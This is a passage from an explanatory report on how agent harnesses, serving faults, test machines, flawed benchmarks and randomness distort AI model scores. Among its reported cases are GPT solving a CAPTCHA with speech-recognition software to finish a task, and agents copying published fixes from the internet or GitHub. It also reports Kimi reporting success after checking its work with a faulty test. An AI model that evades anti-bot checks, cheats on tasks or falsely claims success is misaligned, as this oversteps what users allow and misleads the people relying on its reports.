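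Every configuration got the same tasks and time limits. Each model ran on its own developer's servers at "high" reasoning effort, with default sampling settings and no added skills or memory. Tools, turn limits and the handling of long contexts varied with the harness, and so, perhaps, did the amount of reasoning that "high" allowed. The study therefore measures the effect of a whole harness, not of any one part. These are the numbers of Terminal-Bench 4 tasks solved, out of 63:

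| Model | OpenHands | DeepSeek Harness | Pi | openJiuwen | Claude Code or Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 5** | 36 | 22 | 19 | 26 | 31 |
| **GPT-6 Astra** | 31 | 33 | 38 | 34 | 35 |
| **GLM-5.3** | 26 | 27 | 20 | 26 | – |
| **Kimi K3** | 7 | 11 | 7 | 18 | – |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 | – |

Claude beat GPT in OpenHands but lost to it in the other three shared harnesses. A model doesn't always score highest in its developer's own harness. Claude got its highest scores in Claude Code on the other two benchmarks but not on this one, and GPT never got its highest score in Codex. Only Kimi did best in the same harness, openJiuwen, on all three benchmarks.

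### Dividing a gain of 12 tasks

Suppose a team moves from Claude in Pi to GPT in OpenHands. It solves 31 tasks instead of 19, a gain of 12. The credit for each change depends on which one comes first:

- **Model first:** GPT replaces Claude in Pi (19 to 38, +19), then OpenHands replaces Pi (38 to 31, −7).
- **Harness first:** OpenHands replaces Pi (19 to 36, +17), then GPT replaces Claude (36 to 31, −5).

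In the invented example in the first section, the order changed how much credit each layer got. Here it also changes whether a layer helped or hurt. The model earns +19 or −5, and the harness earns −7 or +17. The interaction is

31 − 38 − 36 + 19 = −24

Averaging over the two orders credits the model with 7 tasks and the harness with 5, for a total of 12. GPT solved an average of 7 more tasks than Claude across the two harnesses, and the two models solved an average of 5 more in OpenHands than in Pi. Either change alone would have gained the team more tasks than both did together, so it should have made only one of them. The averages don't show this, and they make the changes look like two modest improvements that work well together.

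Some of these differences may be chance, because Li and colleagues counted only one run per task. If every task were a coin flip, the difference between two scores out of 63 would have a standard deviation of about 5.6 tasks. The interaction combines four scores, so its standard deviation would be about 7.9 tasks. Real scores probably vary less, since a system solves some tasks nearly every time and others almost never. The losses of 5 and 7 tasks could be chance, but an interaction of 24 tasks is very unlikely to be. The interaction is also negative on the other benchmarks, at −11.4 points on TUA-Bench and −7.5 on ALE-CLI, compared with −38.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.

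The harness also affected cost. GPT cost $4.66 a task in Pi and $19.94 in DeepSeek Harness, where it solved five fewer tasks. Claude cost $20.28 a task in Pi. Total cost divided by the number of tasks solved was about $8 for GPT and $67 for Claude in Pi, compared with $11 for GPT and $23 for Claude in OpenHands.

### What happened after an error

The logs help explain why a harness can suit one model and not another. Li and colleagues compared runs of the same task and model in different harnesses and classified 192 responses to errors, 180 of which the model started without prompting from the harness. The outcome often depended on whether the harness gave the model a usable report of the error.

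One cause was that Pi lets a command run indefinitely unless the model sets a time limit. GPT set one on more than half of its commands in Pi, but Kimi often did not. In one TUA-Bench task, Kimi wrote a script for the image editor GIMP and left out the instruction to quit. In Pi the command never returned, and the run ended at the 40-minute deadline with no output file. Kimi made the same mistake in openJiuwen, which stopped the command after 300 seconds and reported a timeout. Kimi then found the omission and finished successfully after 11 minutes in total. Luck also helped, because the stuck command had already written the image.

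Another cause was the OpenHands rule, described in the section on tool use, that stops a run after repeated identical failures. On one Terminal-Bench task, Kimi had finished its design but sent the same faulty edit request four times, so OpenHands stopped the run before Kimi had written any code. The same design passed in Pi and openJiuwen. openJiuwen has separate tools for writing and editing files, and Kimi didn't make the mistake there.

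The harnesses also differ in how they handle an answer that reaches the output length limit. Pi ends the run, while OpenHands lets the model continue. openJiuwen asks the model to continue and keeps its partial reasoning. It resumed 100 runs across the three benchmarks, and 48 of them went on to score above zero. Resuming made the difference in at most those 48 runs, since some of them might have earned partial credit anyway.

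The openJiuwen harness prompted Kimi to recheck all the requirements before finishing on 54 of the 63 Terminal-Bench tasks, but this didn't decide the outcome in any of the paired runs that the researchers read. On one task, Kimi spent seven more turns rechecking its work with the same faulty test it had written earlier, and again reported success.

A harness feature can also raise the score in a way the user may not want. In one TUA-Bench task, GPT encountered a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out automated visitors. In three harnesses, it stopped and asked the user to complete the test. Pi and DeepSeek Harness ended the run there, and it scored zero. openJiuwen automatically prompted the model to continue, and GPT installed speech-recognition software, solved the audio version and completed the task. This counts as a gain from the harness on the benchmark, but many companies would rather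 their agent had waited for a person.

These mechanisms explain Kimi's and GPT's results better than they explain Claude's 17-task drop between OpenHands and Pi. The researchers read only a few paired runs closely. Some failures were also unrelated to harness design, such as the interrupted connections that cut off 25 of Kimi's 62 runs in Pi.

### Comparing a harness swap with a rerun

A system that runs the same benchmark twice will usually solve a slightly different set of tasks. Liu and Han (2026) measured this variation in *What Does a Harness Buy?* and used it as a baseline for comparison. They ran seven models in Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified, and repeated many of the runs with nothing changed. The agents had no internet access, because in early runs with access, the DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 71% of their attempts.

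On the 45 hardest tasks, changing the harness changed the result on 13% of tasks in the median comparison. Rerunning the same harness also changed 13%. No harness led consistently across the models. On a larger set of 445 tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average over four models (90% interval −0.9 to 1.2), even though mini-SWE-agent offers a single command-line tool and Claude Code has a long system prompt and many tools.

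Some combinations of model and harness still stood out. With Qwen3.8-27B, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points on the larger set. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks and stayed ahead in both runs. Its deficit with Qwen coincided with answers that reached the output limit, which OpenCode did not resume. Li and colleagues found the same weakness in Pi, using a different model and benchmark.

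Liu and Han also calculated that such a test with 45 tasks would miss a real difference of about 12 points half the time, and that detecting a 5-point difference 80% of the time would take about 445 tasks. Terminal-Bench 4's 63 tasks are therefore too few to rank harnesses with similar scores, but enough to detect a difference as large as the 27 points between Claude's scores in OpenHands and Pi.

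*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also supports the finding of large interactions between model and harness. It tested four models in each of four harnesses, with four attempts at every task. On 45 software repair tasks, DeepSeek V4 Flash Preview beat MiniMax M3 in Codex, with average scores of 36.1% and 30.6%, but MiniMax won in OpenCode by 62.8% to 32.2%.

The gap was even larger on ClawMark, a benchmark of office work that spans several simulated days. Kimi K2.7 averaged 70.4 out of 100 in OpenCode but only about 12 in Pi and Codex, although nearly all its runs in those two harnesses ended normally. A fault found in the logs isn't necessarily the cause of a low score. In 40.5% of the Pi runs, the model wrote in its reasoning that it would do something and then sent no instruction to do it, but these runs scored less than 1.3 points below the others, so the fault explains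 very little of the 58-point gap.

### Two studies that seem to disagree

Researchers have also tried to state how much models and harnesses matter in general. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, ran GLM-5.3, Kimi K3 and a model called Inkling in mini-SWE-agent, Pi and OpenCode. Each of the nine combinations attempted the same 642 software tasks. The researchers then divided the variation in the results into parts:

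| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| **Task** | 31.7% |
| **Model** | 2.65% |
| **Harness** | 0.29% |
| **Interaction of model and harness** | 0.36% |
| **Everything else, including chance** | 65.0% |

To see where the small numbers come from, count each success as 1 and each failure as 0. If the overall success rate is p, these results have a variance of p(1 − p). The share due to the model is

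variance of the models' average scores / p(1 − p)

The overall success rate was about 93.9%, which gives a variance of 0.057. The three models averaged 96.2%, 97.1% and 88.5%, and the variance of those averages is 0.0015, or about 2.6% of the total variance. All nine combinations scored between 84.1% and 97.7%, so neither models nor harnesses had much room to differ.

Changing the harness can also affect a model's score a lot even when the harness share is small. The same calculation for the four shared harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4 gives 13.6% for the model, 0.3% for the harness and 1.5% for the interaction, but Claude's score ranged from 19 to 36 depending on the harness. The harness share counts only a harness's average advantage across all the models. Pi was the best harness for GPT and the worst for Claude, so much of its effect cancels out in the average.

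The shares also depend on which systems the researchers include. Leaving out tasks and chance, the differences between configurations divide as follows:

| Configurations | Model | Harness | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| **SWE-Bench Pro V2, three models in three harnesses** | 80% | 9% | 11% |
| **Terminal-Bench 4, five models in four harnesses** | 88% | 2% | 10% |
| **Terminal-Bench 4, Claude and GPT in OpenHands and Pi** | 22% | 11% | 66% |

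Differences between models account for 88% of the variation in scores on Terminal-Bench 4. Removing the weaker models and two of the harnesses cuts that share to 22%, although the remaining scores stay the same.

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues reached what looks like the opposite conclusion, that harnesses explain more of the variation than models do. They used the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public record of agents' scores and costs on benchmarks in software, science and web browsing. Their data covers 18 models, and many of them appear in both a general-purpose harness and one built for the benchmark. They fitted

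ln(score / (1 − score)) = benchmark effect + b × ln(price) + model or harness effect

Benchmark and price alone explained about 52% of the variation, after an adjustment for the number of fitted terms. Adding an effect for each harness improved the fit more than adding an effect for each model.

Several choices push this result towards the harness, most importantly the control for price. Suppose the left side of the formula normally rises by 1 when the price rises tenfold. A stronger model that costs ten times as much and raises it by exactly 1 then gets no credit, because its price already predicts the improvement, while a harness that achieves the same score at a tenth of the price gets full credit. The formula therefore measures something closer to value for money than to ability.

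Dan and colleagues did not adjust for price, though their harnesses differed most clearly in cost. Kimi K3's scores in Pi and mini-SWE-agent were within 1.5 points of each other, but it used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. Pi would probably have received much more credit if they had controlled for price.

The harnesses also differed more in the leaderboard data. Dan and colleagues compared three general-purpose coding harnesses, while Gundlach and colleagues mostly compared a general-purpose harness with specialised ones, which can contain a lot of knowledge about the task. At the extreme, most of a system's performance can come from the harness. *How Much Heavy Lifting Can an Agent Harness Do?* (Jung and Son, 2026) describes a program that played a version of Battleship without calling a language model. Adding code that planned its shots and questions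 raised its win rate from 50.0% to 74.1% over 54 games. GPT-5 mini won 77.8% when it chose every move without this code.

Most of the leaderboard's harnesses appear on only one benchmark, so the formula can fit the effect of each one to its benchmark. A model appears on many benchmarks but gets a single effect for all of them, so the formula can't represent a model that is strong at programming and weak at web browsing. Gundlach and colleagues warn that specialised harnesses may be overfitted to their benchmarks, and that their own results depend on the general-purpose harness used as the baseline.

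Finally, the percentages are shares of different totals. Gundlach and colleagues analysed one score for each system on each benchmark, which already averages over tasks and much of the chance variation. In Dan and colleagues' figures, tasks and the residual make up nearly 97% of the total. So 0.3% in one study and "more than the model" in the other can both be correct. The leaderboard analysis is more relevant to a buyer who wants the cheapest way to reach a given score on one kind of task, and the SWE-Bench Pro V2 results to someone choosing among good general-purpose coding harnesses regardless of cost.

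### Large differences between models in one harness

Even on Terminal-Bench 4, changing the harness did not close the gap between DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT. DeepSeek solved 6 tasks in its best harness, and GPT solved 31 in its worst. There was a similar gap on the 45 hardest SWE-bench Verified tasks, where Qwen3.6-35B-A3B solved 10 or 11 in Claude Code, depending on the run, and Claude Opus 5.5 solved 36 or 37. Liu and Han also cite the benchmark Agents' Last Exam, on which scores differed by up to 16.8 points among twelve models in one harness and by up to 4.9 points among five harnesses with one model.

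To measure progress over time, one can keep the harness fixed while developers release new models. Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Model*, collected such results from the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard. Combining their figures for two generations of Claude gives:

| | mini-SWE-agent | OpenHands | Gain from the harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude 3.7 Sonnet** | 52.8% | 66.4% | 13.6 |
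| **Claude 4 Sonnet** | 64.9% | 70.4% | 5.5 |
| **Gain from the model** | 12.1 | 4.0 | |

In the simple harness, switching to the new model raised the score by 12.1 points, bringing it close to the old model's score in the more elaborate harness. The two improvements partly overlap: making both changes gained 8.1 points less than the sum of their separate gains (an interaction of −8.1 points). If this pattern held generally, harnesses would matter less with each generation of models.

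On larger tasks, however, Hu and colleagues found that stronger models can gain more from a harness. They tested ten Qwen and DeepSeek models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode. On software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, OpenCode's advantage fell from about 6 points with Qwen3-Max to 2.7 with the stronger Qwen3.7-Max. On ProgramBench, where an agent writes a whole program from scratch, only the newest models consistently did better in OpenCode. One possible reason is that developers have trained models heavily on repair tasks, so strong models need less help with them. A long, open-ended task leaves more for the harness to organise, but the model has to be good enough to use the harness's features.

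Hu and colleagues then added features to mini-SWE-agent separately and measured Qwen3.7-Max on ProgramBench. Dedicated file tools added 4.6 points. Letting the model delegate to helper agents designed for the task added 5.9, but general-purpose helpers lowered the score. Compressing old parts of the conversation reduced input tokens by 54% but lowered the score by 4.9 points, probably because it removed requirements that the model still needed. All the features together added 7.4 points, less than the 10.5-point sum of the gains from the file tools and the dedicated helpers.

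When a newer generation of a model scores higher in the same harness, the model has improved, but the gain doesn't show which part of its training was responsible. Some of it may come from RL inside a harness, which trains the model to do things the harness code once did. A model may be too small to learn all of these skills. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) trained small models on records of the same models working in a harness, and found that without the harness, a larger model was needed to match the original model and harness together.

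### Compute-equivalent gain

A harness gain on one benchmark and a model gain on another are hard to compare in percentage points. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed an early common unit, the compute-equivalent gain. It expresses an improvement as the increase in training compute that would have had the same effect:

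1. Measure the score p of a model trained with compute C.
2. Add the technique, such as a new harness, and measure the new score p*.
3. Estimate the compute C′ that a model would need to reach p* without the technique.
4. Divide: compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

A gain of 5 means that the technique helped as much on that benchmark as training with five times the compute. Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and took the scores from published papers. Some of their estimates were:

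| Technique | Compute-equivalent gain | Cost of running the model |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved examples in the prompt** | over 26 on SuperGLUE, a set of language tests | 5 to 50 times as much |
| **Reasoning step by step** | over 9 on several benchmarks | up to 10 times as much |
| **Fine-tuning to use tools (Toolformer)** | over 20 on tests of facts and mathematics | unchanged |
| **Harness that searches over solutions (LATS)** | over 10 on HumanEval, a programming test | about 80 times as much |

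The estimate for LATS comes from a single comparison. GPT-3.5 in the LATS harness scored higher on HumanEval than GPT-4 with a basic prompt. The researchers estimated that OpenAI had used ten times as much compute to train GPT-4, so the harness was equivalent to more than a tenfold increase in training compute. This is a lower bound because the comparison doesn't show how much training compute a model with a basic prompt would need to match GPT-3.5 in LATS exactly. The estimate also attributes the whole difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to compute, though OpenAI may have improved its data and methods too.

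On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, the same harness had an estimated compute-equivalent gain of about 400, but the researchers had only two data points and called the estimate very uncertain. Even a precise estimate would apply only to that benchmark. A compute-equivalent gain of 10 doesn't make a technique as useful as ten times the training compute, because more compute tends to improve a model at many things, while a technique such as giving it a calculator mainly helps with arithmetic.

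The unit also leaves out the computation used to produce each answer. LATS used about 80 times as much computation per problem as the basic prompt did, and some of its advantage came from the extra computation. Davidson and colleagues list that computation separately, so quoting only the factor of 10 omits it.

Some harness gains can't be expressed in this unit. A language model without tools can't operate laboratory equipment, however much compute its developer uses to train it, so there is no C′ to estimate. Davidson and colleagues gave no figure in such cases.

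The gain can also depend on the model, which Davidson and colleagues acknowledged but did not try to measure. On Terminal-Bench 4, Claude solved 17 more tasks with OpenHands than with Pi, while GPT solved 7 fewer. Replacing Pi with OpenHands would therefore have a compute-equivalent gain above 1 for Claude and below 1 for GPT.

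## Claude Code and benchmark servers: changes with the same weights

The researchers who compared harnesses on Terminal-Bench 4 knew which harness each model was running in. Users of a commercial product usually can't see when the software around the model changes, so they may blame or credit the model instead. Anthropic has published two investigations of complaints that Claude had got worse, and both times it found the causes in software, with the weights unchanged. Users can misread gains in the same way, because undoing a bad software change can look like the release of a better model.

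### Serving faults in August 2025

In early August 2025, some users began reporting worse answers from Claude. Anthropic couldn't at first distinguish these reports from the complaints it normally receives, and it opened an investigation only in late August. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes three overlapping faults in the serving software:

| Fault | Began | Main fixes | Symptom |
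|---|---|---|---|
| **Some Claude Sonnet 4 requests went to servers set up for inputs of up to a million tokens** | 5 August | 4–16 September | Worse answers, often repeatedly for the same users |
| **A faulty setting on one type of chip gave unlikely tokens a high probability** | 25 August | 2 September | Thai or Chinese characters in English answers, obvious syntax errors in code |
| **A compiler fault sometimes removed the likeliest tokens from consideration** | 25–26 August | 4–12 September | Erratic quality, with the same prompt working once and then failing |

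A workaround from December 2024 had been hiding the compiler fault. Engineers had added it for a related problem, in which the servers occasionally dropped the most probable token. They removed it in August because they believed they had fixed the cause, and this exposed the deeper fault.

Anthropic's tests missed the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. The overall success rate could also have hidden it. The routing fault at first affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests, so even if all of those had failed, the overall rate would have fallen by at most 0.8 points. On 29 August, a routine load-balancing change made the fault more common, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests. If it lowered the success rate of those requests by 10 points, the overall rate would have fallen by only 1.6 points. But a user whose request went to the wrong server was likely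 to be sent there again, so the bad answers were concentrated among a few users and most people noticed nothing.

Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. They isolated the faults by using specific user reports, rolling back recent changes and writing a short program that reproduced the compiler fault. The program gave correct results on ordinary processors and wrong ones on Google's AI chips, so the error had to come from how the code ran on those chips. They never reproduced this fault on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there as a precaution. A Sonnet 4 user who noticed better answers in the first week of September could not have told which fix was responsible, and might well have guessed that Anthropic had released a better model.

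### Three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026

The second investigation concerned Claude Code. On 14 April 2026, Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash*, reported widespread complaints about Claude's performance. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* followed later that month and identified three changes:

| Change | Active | Symptom |
|---|---|---|
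| **Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium** | 4 March – 7 April | Claude Code seemed less intelligent |
| **Earlier reasoning deleted on every turn once a session had been idle for an hour** | 26 March – 10 April | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool, usage limits running out early |
| **Instruction to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in the final answer** | 16 – 20 April | Worse coding |

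The first two affected Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and the third also affected the new Opus 4.7. When Nolan's article appeared, Anthropic had reversed the first and fixed the second but had not yet made the third. The date of a complaint therefore does not reliably show when a fault was active.

Anthropic's tests failed differently in each case. The company knew that medium effort gave slightly worse results, but accepted this because high effort sometimes made Claude Code appear frozen. It misjudged how much users would mind. Most users kept the new default, even after Anthropic made the setting more visible.

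The second change was meant to delete old reasoning once, when someone returned to an idle session. A bug made it keep deleting reasoning, so Claude kept working without a record of why it had made its earlier choices. The bug got past code reviews and automated tests, which didn't cover sessions left idle for an hour. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. One of them changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions. Finding the cause took more than a week.

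The word limit had passed several weeks of internal testing. Anthropic found its effect only by removing lines from the system prompt and rerunning a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. A single bad result among many tests can be due to chance, though a similar drop in two models makes that less likely.

Developers who called the models directly through the API were unaffected, which suggested that the harness caused the problem rather than the weights or the serving software. An outsider could have tested this by running identical tasks through Claude Code and through another harness using the API, with the same effort setting in both.

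Between early and late April, Claude Code's default effort rose from medium to "xhigh", a setting above high, and the deletion bug was fixed. If a user compared Opus 4.6 in early April with Opus 4.7 at the end of the month, both on default settings, some of any improvement would have come from these two changes. Isolating the effect of the model would require running both models in the repaired version at equal effort.

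OpenAI's coding team investigated similar complaints about Codex in October 2025 and found less clear causes. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reports no single large fault, only smaller problems and gradual shifts in behaviour, some of them encouraged by new features such as the compression of long conversations.

### Memory limits on the test machine

A benchmark score also depends on the machine where the agent works. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, from February 2026, began after the company's scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0 differed from the public leaderboard. Each task in the benchmark has a recommended amount of processing power and memory. Anthropic's system treated that amount as a hard limit and stopped any task that exceeded it even briefly, while the leaderboard's system allowed short spikes.

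Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no limit, with the same Claude model, harness and tasks. These are the results it reports for three of them:

| Limit | Runs lost to machine errors | Score compared with the strict limit |
|---|---|---|
| **Recommended amount, strictly enforced** | 5.8% | – |
| **Three times the recommended amount** | 2.1% | about +2 points, within noise |
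| **No limit** | 0.5% | +6 points |

Tripling the limit prevented many crashes but hardly changed the score, because most of the tasks that had crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit added almost 4 more points, but machine errors fell by only 1.6 points, so avoided crashes can explain less than half of that gain. The rest came from solutions that need a lot of memory, such as installing large software packages or running heavy tests.

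The memory limit may also change which model scores higher. In one statistics task, some models start by installing a standard set of data-science packages, which exhausts a tight memory limit before they write any of the solution. Others write the mathematics from scratch and need much less memory. A tight limit favours the second group, so part of the score difference between two models can come from the memory limit.

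The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, where giving the agent five times as much memory raised the score by 1.54 points across 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Anthropic advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test set-ups are documented and matched. Its staff have also noticed scores changing with the time of day, possibly because of API traffic, but they haven't measured this.

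Mismatched software can also cause individual runs to fail. In the SWE-Bench Pro V2 harness comparison, Pi and OpenCode gave the agent a different version of Node (a program that runs JavaScript) than the grader used. In 13 runs, the agent rebuilt part of the project with its own version, the grader then crashed, and Dan and colleagues counted the run as a failure. Those runs were only about 0.2% of the 5,778 total, but five of them were Kimi K3's runs in Pi, where the model solved ten fewer tasks than in mini-SWE-agent. If those five solutions were correct, the version mismatch accounts for half of that gap.

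Epoch AI notes that OpenAI tested o3 and o4-mini on only 477 of SWE-bench Verified's 500 problems because of infrastructure trouble. A model that scores 70% on those 477 could score anywhere from 66.8% to 71.4% on all 500, depending on how it does on the other 23.

### Had GPT-4 got worse?

In 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 had got worse since its release that March. OpenAI offered dated March and June versions through its API, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) gave both the same questions in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* In this case the weights had probably changed through further fine-tuning, but the argument was about whether the model had lost any ability.

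The first version of their paper reported that GPT-4's accuracy at identifying prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%, and the share of its programs that ran exactly as returned from 52% to 10%. Journalists asked whether ChatGPT was getting dumber, but Zou told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models had improved or declined.

In *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, Narayanan and Kapoor objected to both measurements. The June version had started adding text around its programs, including the marks that format code in a chat window. The test submitted this text along with the program, so working code could fail. As with exact matching in the emergence debate, the scoring rule had produced a large change in results that was weak evidence of a change in ability.

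The mathematics test contained only prime numbers. When Narayanan and Kapoor tried 500 composite numbers instead, the March version almost always answered "prime" and the June version almost always answered "composite". Accuracy on the original test had therefore fallen sharply because the model's usual guess had changed.

Chen and colleagues later expanded the study. They added 500 composite numbers and rescored the programs after removing the extra text. These are some of GPT-4's results:

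| | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| **Programs correct as returned** | 52.0% | 10.0% |
| **Programs correct without the extra text** | 52.0% | 70.0% |
| **Prime or composite, told to reason step by step** | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| **Prime or composite, told to answer directly** | 59.6% | 51.0% |
| **Question-answering agent (HotpotQA)** | 1.2% | 37.8% |

Removing the text changes the coding result from a loss of 42 points to a gain of 18. The gain is only nine problems out of 50, close to what chance could produce, but the apparent decline clearly came from formatting. The formatting was still a problem for anyone whose software ran the model's output directly.

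The mathematics results are harder to dismiss. On the mixed set, always answering "prime" would score 50%, and the March version scored 84%. The two groups may disagree because they chose different composites. Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random from between 1,000 and 20,000. About 95% of composites in that range have a prime factor below 30, and many are even. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded all numbers with factors that small. A model that could spot easy composites and called everything else prime would do well on Chen and colleagues' composites and badly on Narayanan and Kapoor's.

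Much of the drop also came from the June version not following the instruction to reason. Its average answer shrank from 638 characters to 4. When both versions had to answer directly, the gap narrowed from 32.9 points to 8.6. Most of the decline therefore seems to come from the model writing less before answering, which a different prompt might have reversed.

The apparently huge gain in the last row has a similar weakness, because the harness accepted only responses in a particular format. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, the March version found the right answer but wrote it in another format, so the harness returned an error. Someone who saw only the two scores might have concluded that GPT-4 had learned to combine facts from several sources.

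### Why OpenAI gave up SWE-bench Verified

A test can be faulty even when every run goes smoothly. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of its 500 problems. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons.

The first is that some tests reject correct solutions. Auditors examined the 138 problems that o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs, with at least six engineers reviewing each problem. They found serious flaws in 59.4%:

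- **Tests that were too narrow (35.5%)** required one particular implementation. In one problem, the hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never mentions. A working solution with any other function name fails.
- **Tests that were too wide (18.8%)** checked things the task hadn't asked for. One description covered a single fault in a mathematical function, but the tests also checked the repair of two others.
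- **Other flaws** accounted for the remaining 5.1%.

The 59.4% doesn't apply to the whole benchmark, because the auditors chose problems that were hard for o3. It represents about 82 problems, or 16% of the 500. If no model could pass those, the highest possible score would be about 84%, and the best published score was already 80.9%.

The second reason is contamination. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. On one of them, the tests required a parameter that the description did not specify, and the model mentioned in its reasoning that a later release of the software had introduced it. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three reproduced the original human-written fix or details of the task word for word. The 31 passes are worth 6.2 points, about as much as the best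 published score had risen in the previous six months (from 74.9% to 80.9%). That rise is therefore weak evidence of better programming, though this doesn't prove that memorisation caused it.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. By July, OpenAI had estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's tasks were broken too. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks to produce version 2, although many of the repairs affected only the grading files.

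Such repairs can raise scores without any change to the models. The old grading program couldn't apply its hidden tests if the agent had edited the same file, and Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 lost a total of 44 runs this way. The new program grades such solutions normally. In one task, the tests required an application to be listed as "Sample", but the instructions led agents to write "Sample.app". After engineers clarified the instructions, five systems solved the task, which none had solved before.

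Other corrections lower scores. One leading model had passed 351 tasks by copying published solutions from GitHub, and it passed only 237 of them when GitHub was blocked. The 114 lost tasks were worth about 16 points on the original benchmark. Because scores from the two versions aren't comparable, measuring how much a newer model has improved requires running the older model on version 2 as well.

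### How large a difference has to be

Results can differ even when nothing has changed, as Liu and Han's reruns showed. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, ten times at each of two randomness settings. The gap between the best and worst of the ten scores ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations, and the standard deviation was typically about 1.5 points.

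Runs still differed with random sampling turned off, because small differences in the chips' arithmetic can change a token. In one pair of runs, the first 93 tokens were identical, then one run continued with "Let me search" and the other with "Let me check". The first run searched a single file and later put its change in the wrong place, while the second searched the whole directory and solved the task.

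On harder comparisons, chance can affect scores more than all the researchers' deliberate changes combined. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) reports that differences between configurations explained 46.1% of the variation in scores on four tasks, and differences between repeated runs of the same configuration explained the other 53.9%.

To estimate how much chance matters in a simple case, take a system that solves half of 100 tasks, and treat each task as an independent coin flip. The standard error of its score is

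√(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 points

A second, independent run has the same error, so the standard error of the difference between them is

√(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points

To be significant at the usual 95% level, the difference has to exceed 1.96 × 7.1, or about 14 points. Two identical systems could therefore score 50 and 58, but probably not 50 and 65. A real improvement of exactly 14 points would pass this threshold only about half the time. An improvement would have to be about 20 points for the test to detect it 80% of the time.

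As with the Terminal-Bench 4 scores, the coin-flip assumption probably overstates the variation between runs on the same tasks. If a system solves half of the tasks 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, its average is still 50%, but the standard error across reruns is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), or 3 points. The threshold for the difference then falls to about 8 points.

More tasks or more runs reduce it further. Bjarnason and colleagues found a standard deviation of 1.5 points on 500 tasks, so two single runs have to differ by about 4 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. They calculate that detecting a 2-point improvement 80% of the time takes nine runs of each system, and that a 1-point improvement takes 36. Averaging reduces only chance variation. If one system had more memory or a higher effort setting, the average of 36 runs would still include that advantage.

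## OpenAI's pretraining loss record, 2022 to 2026

To measure a base model's loss, a tester feeds the model existing text and records the probability it gives to each token that actually comes next. The model performs no task, so memory limits, answer formats and harness changes can't alter its loss on a fixed text. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published this measure for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all scored on the same text from its own codebase, which it had held out of training. The loss barely changed for almost three years, then fell quickly in 2026. Hardly anyone disputes that pretraining improved, but researchers disagree about how suddenly it did and why.

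Pachocki describes a language model as a compressor. A program can use a model's predictions to store a text in less space, spending about −log₂ p bits on a token to which the model gave probability p. A model with loss L therefore needs about L / ln 2 bits per token:

| Model | Loss | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-3.5** | about 0.99 | 1.43 |
| **GPT-4** | about 0.91 | 1.31 |
| **GPT-4o** | 0.904 | 1.30 |
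| **GPT-4.5** | 0.876 | 1.26 |
| **o3** | 0.902 | 1.30 |
| **First model with groundbreaking results in mathematics** | about 0.76 | 1.10 |

The rounded figures come from overfeed.news, which also reports that OpenAI expects "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.70. According to Mowshowitz, GPT-5.2's loss was still close to GPT-4's. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3, was much lower by GPT-6.2, and was lower still in an unreleased model.

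A loss of L corresponds to a typical probability of e^(−L) for the right token. This probability rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 40% for GPT-4 and 47% for the model with a loss of 0.76.

Loss isolates pretraining well because the tester supplies the true token after each prediction, even if the model would have written a different one. An early mistake therefore can't affect later predictions, and there is nothing for retries, tools or a better prompt to fix. Loss also has no pass mark that could make a small improvement look like a jump.

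The boundary between pretraining and post-training is somewhat unclear, so if OpenAI measured its models after mid-training, the record includes gains that some researchers would credit to post-training.

### A line with one bend

Cotra and Denain, working with Tom Cunningham, fitted two straight segments that meet at a break. With t in years, their result amounts to

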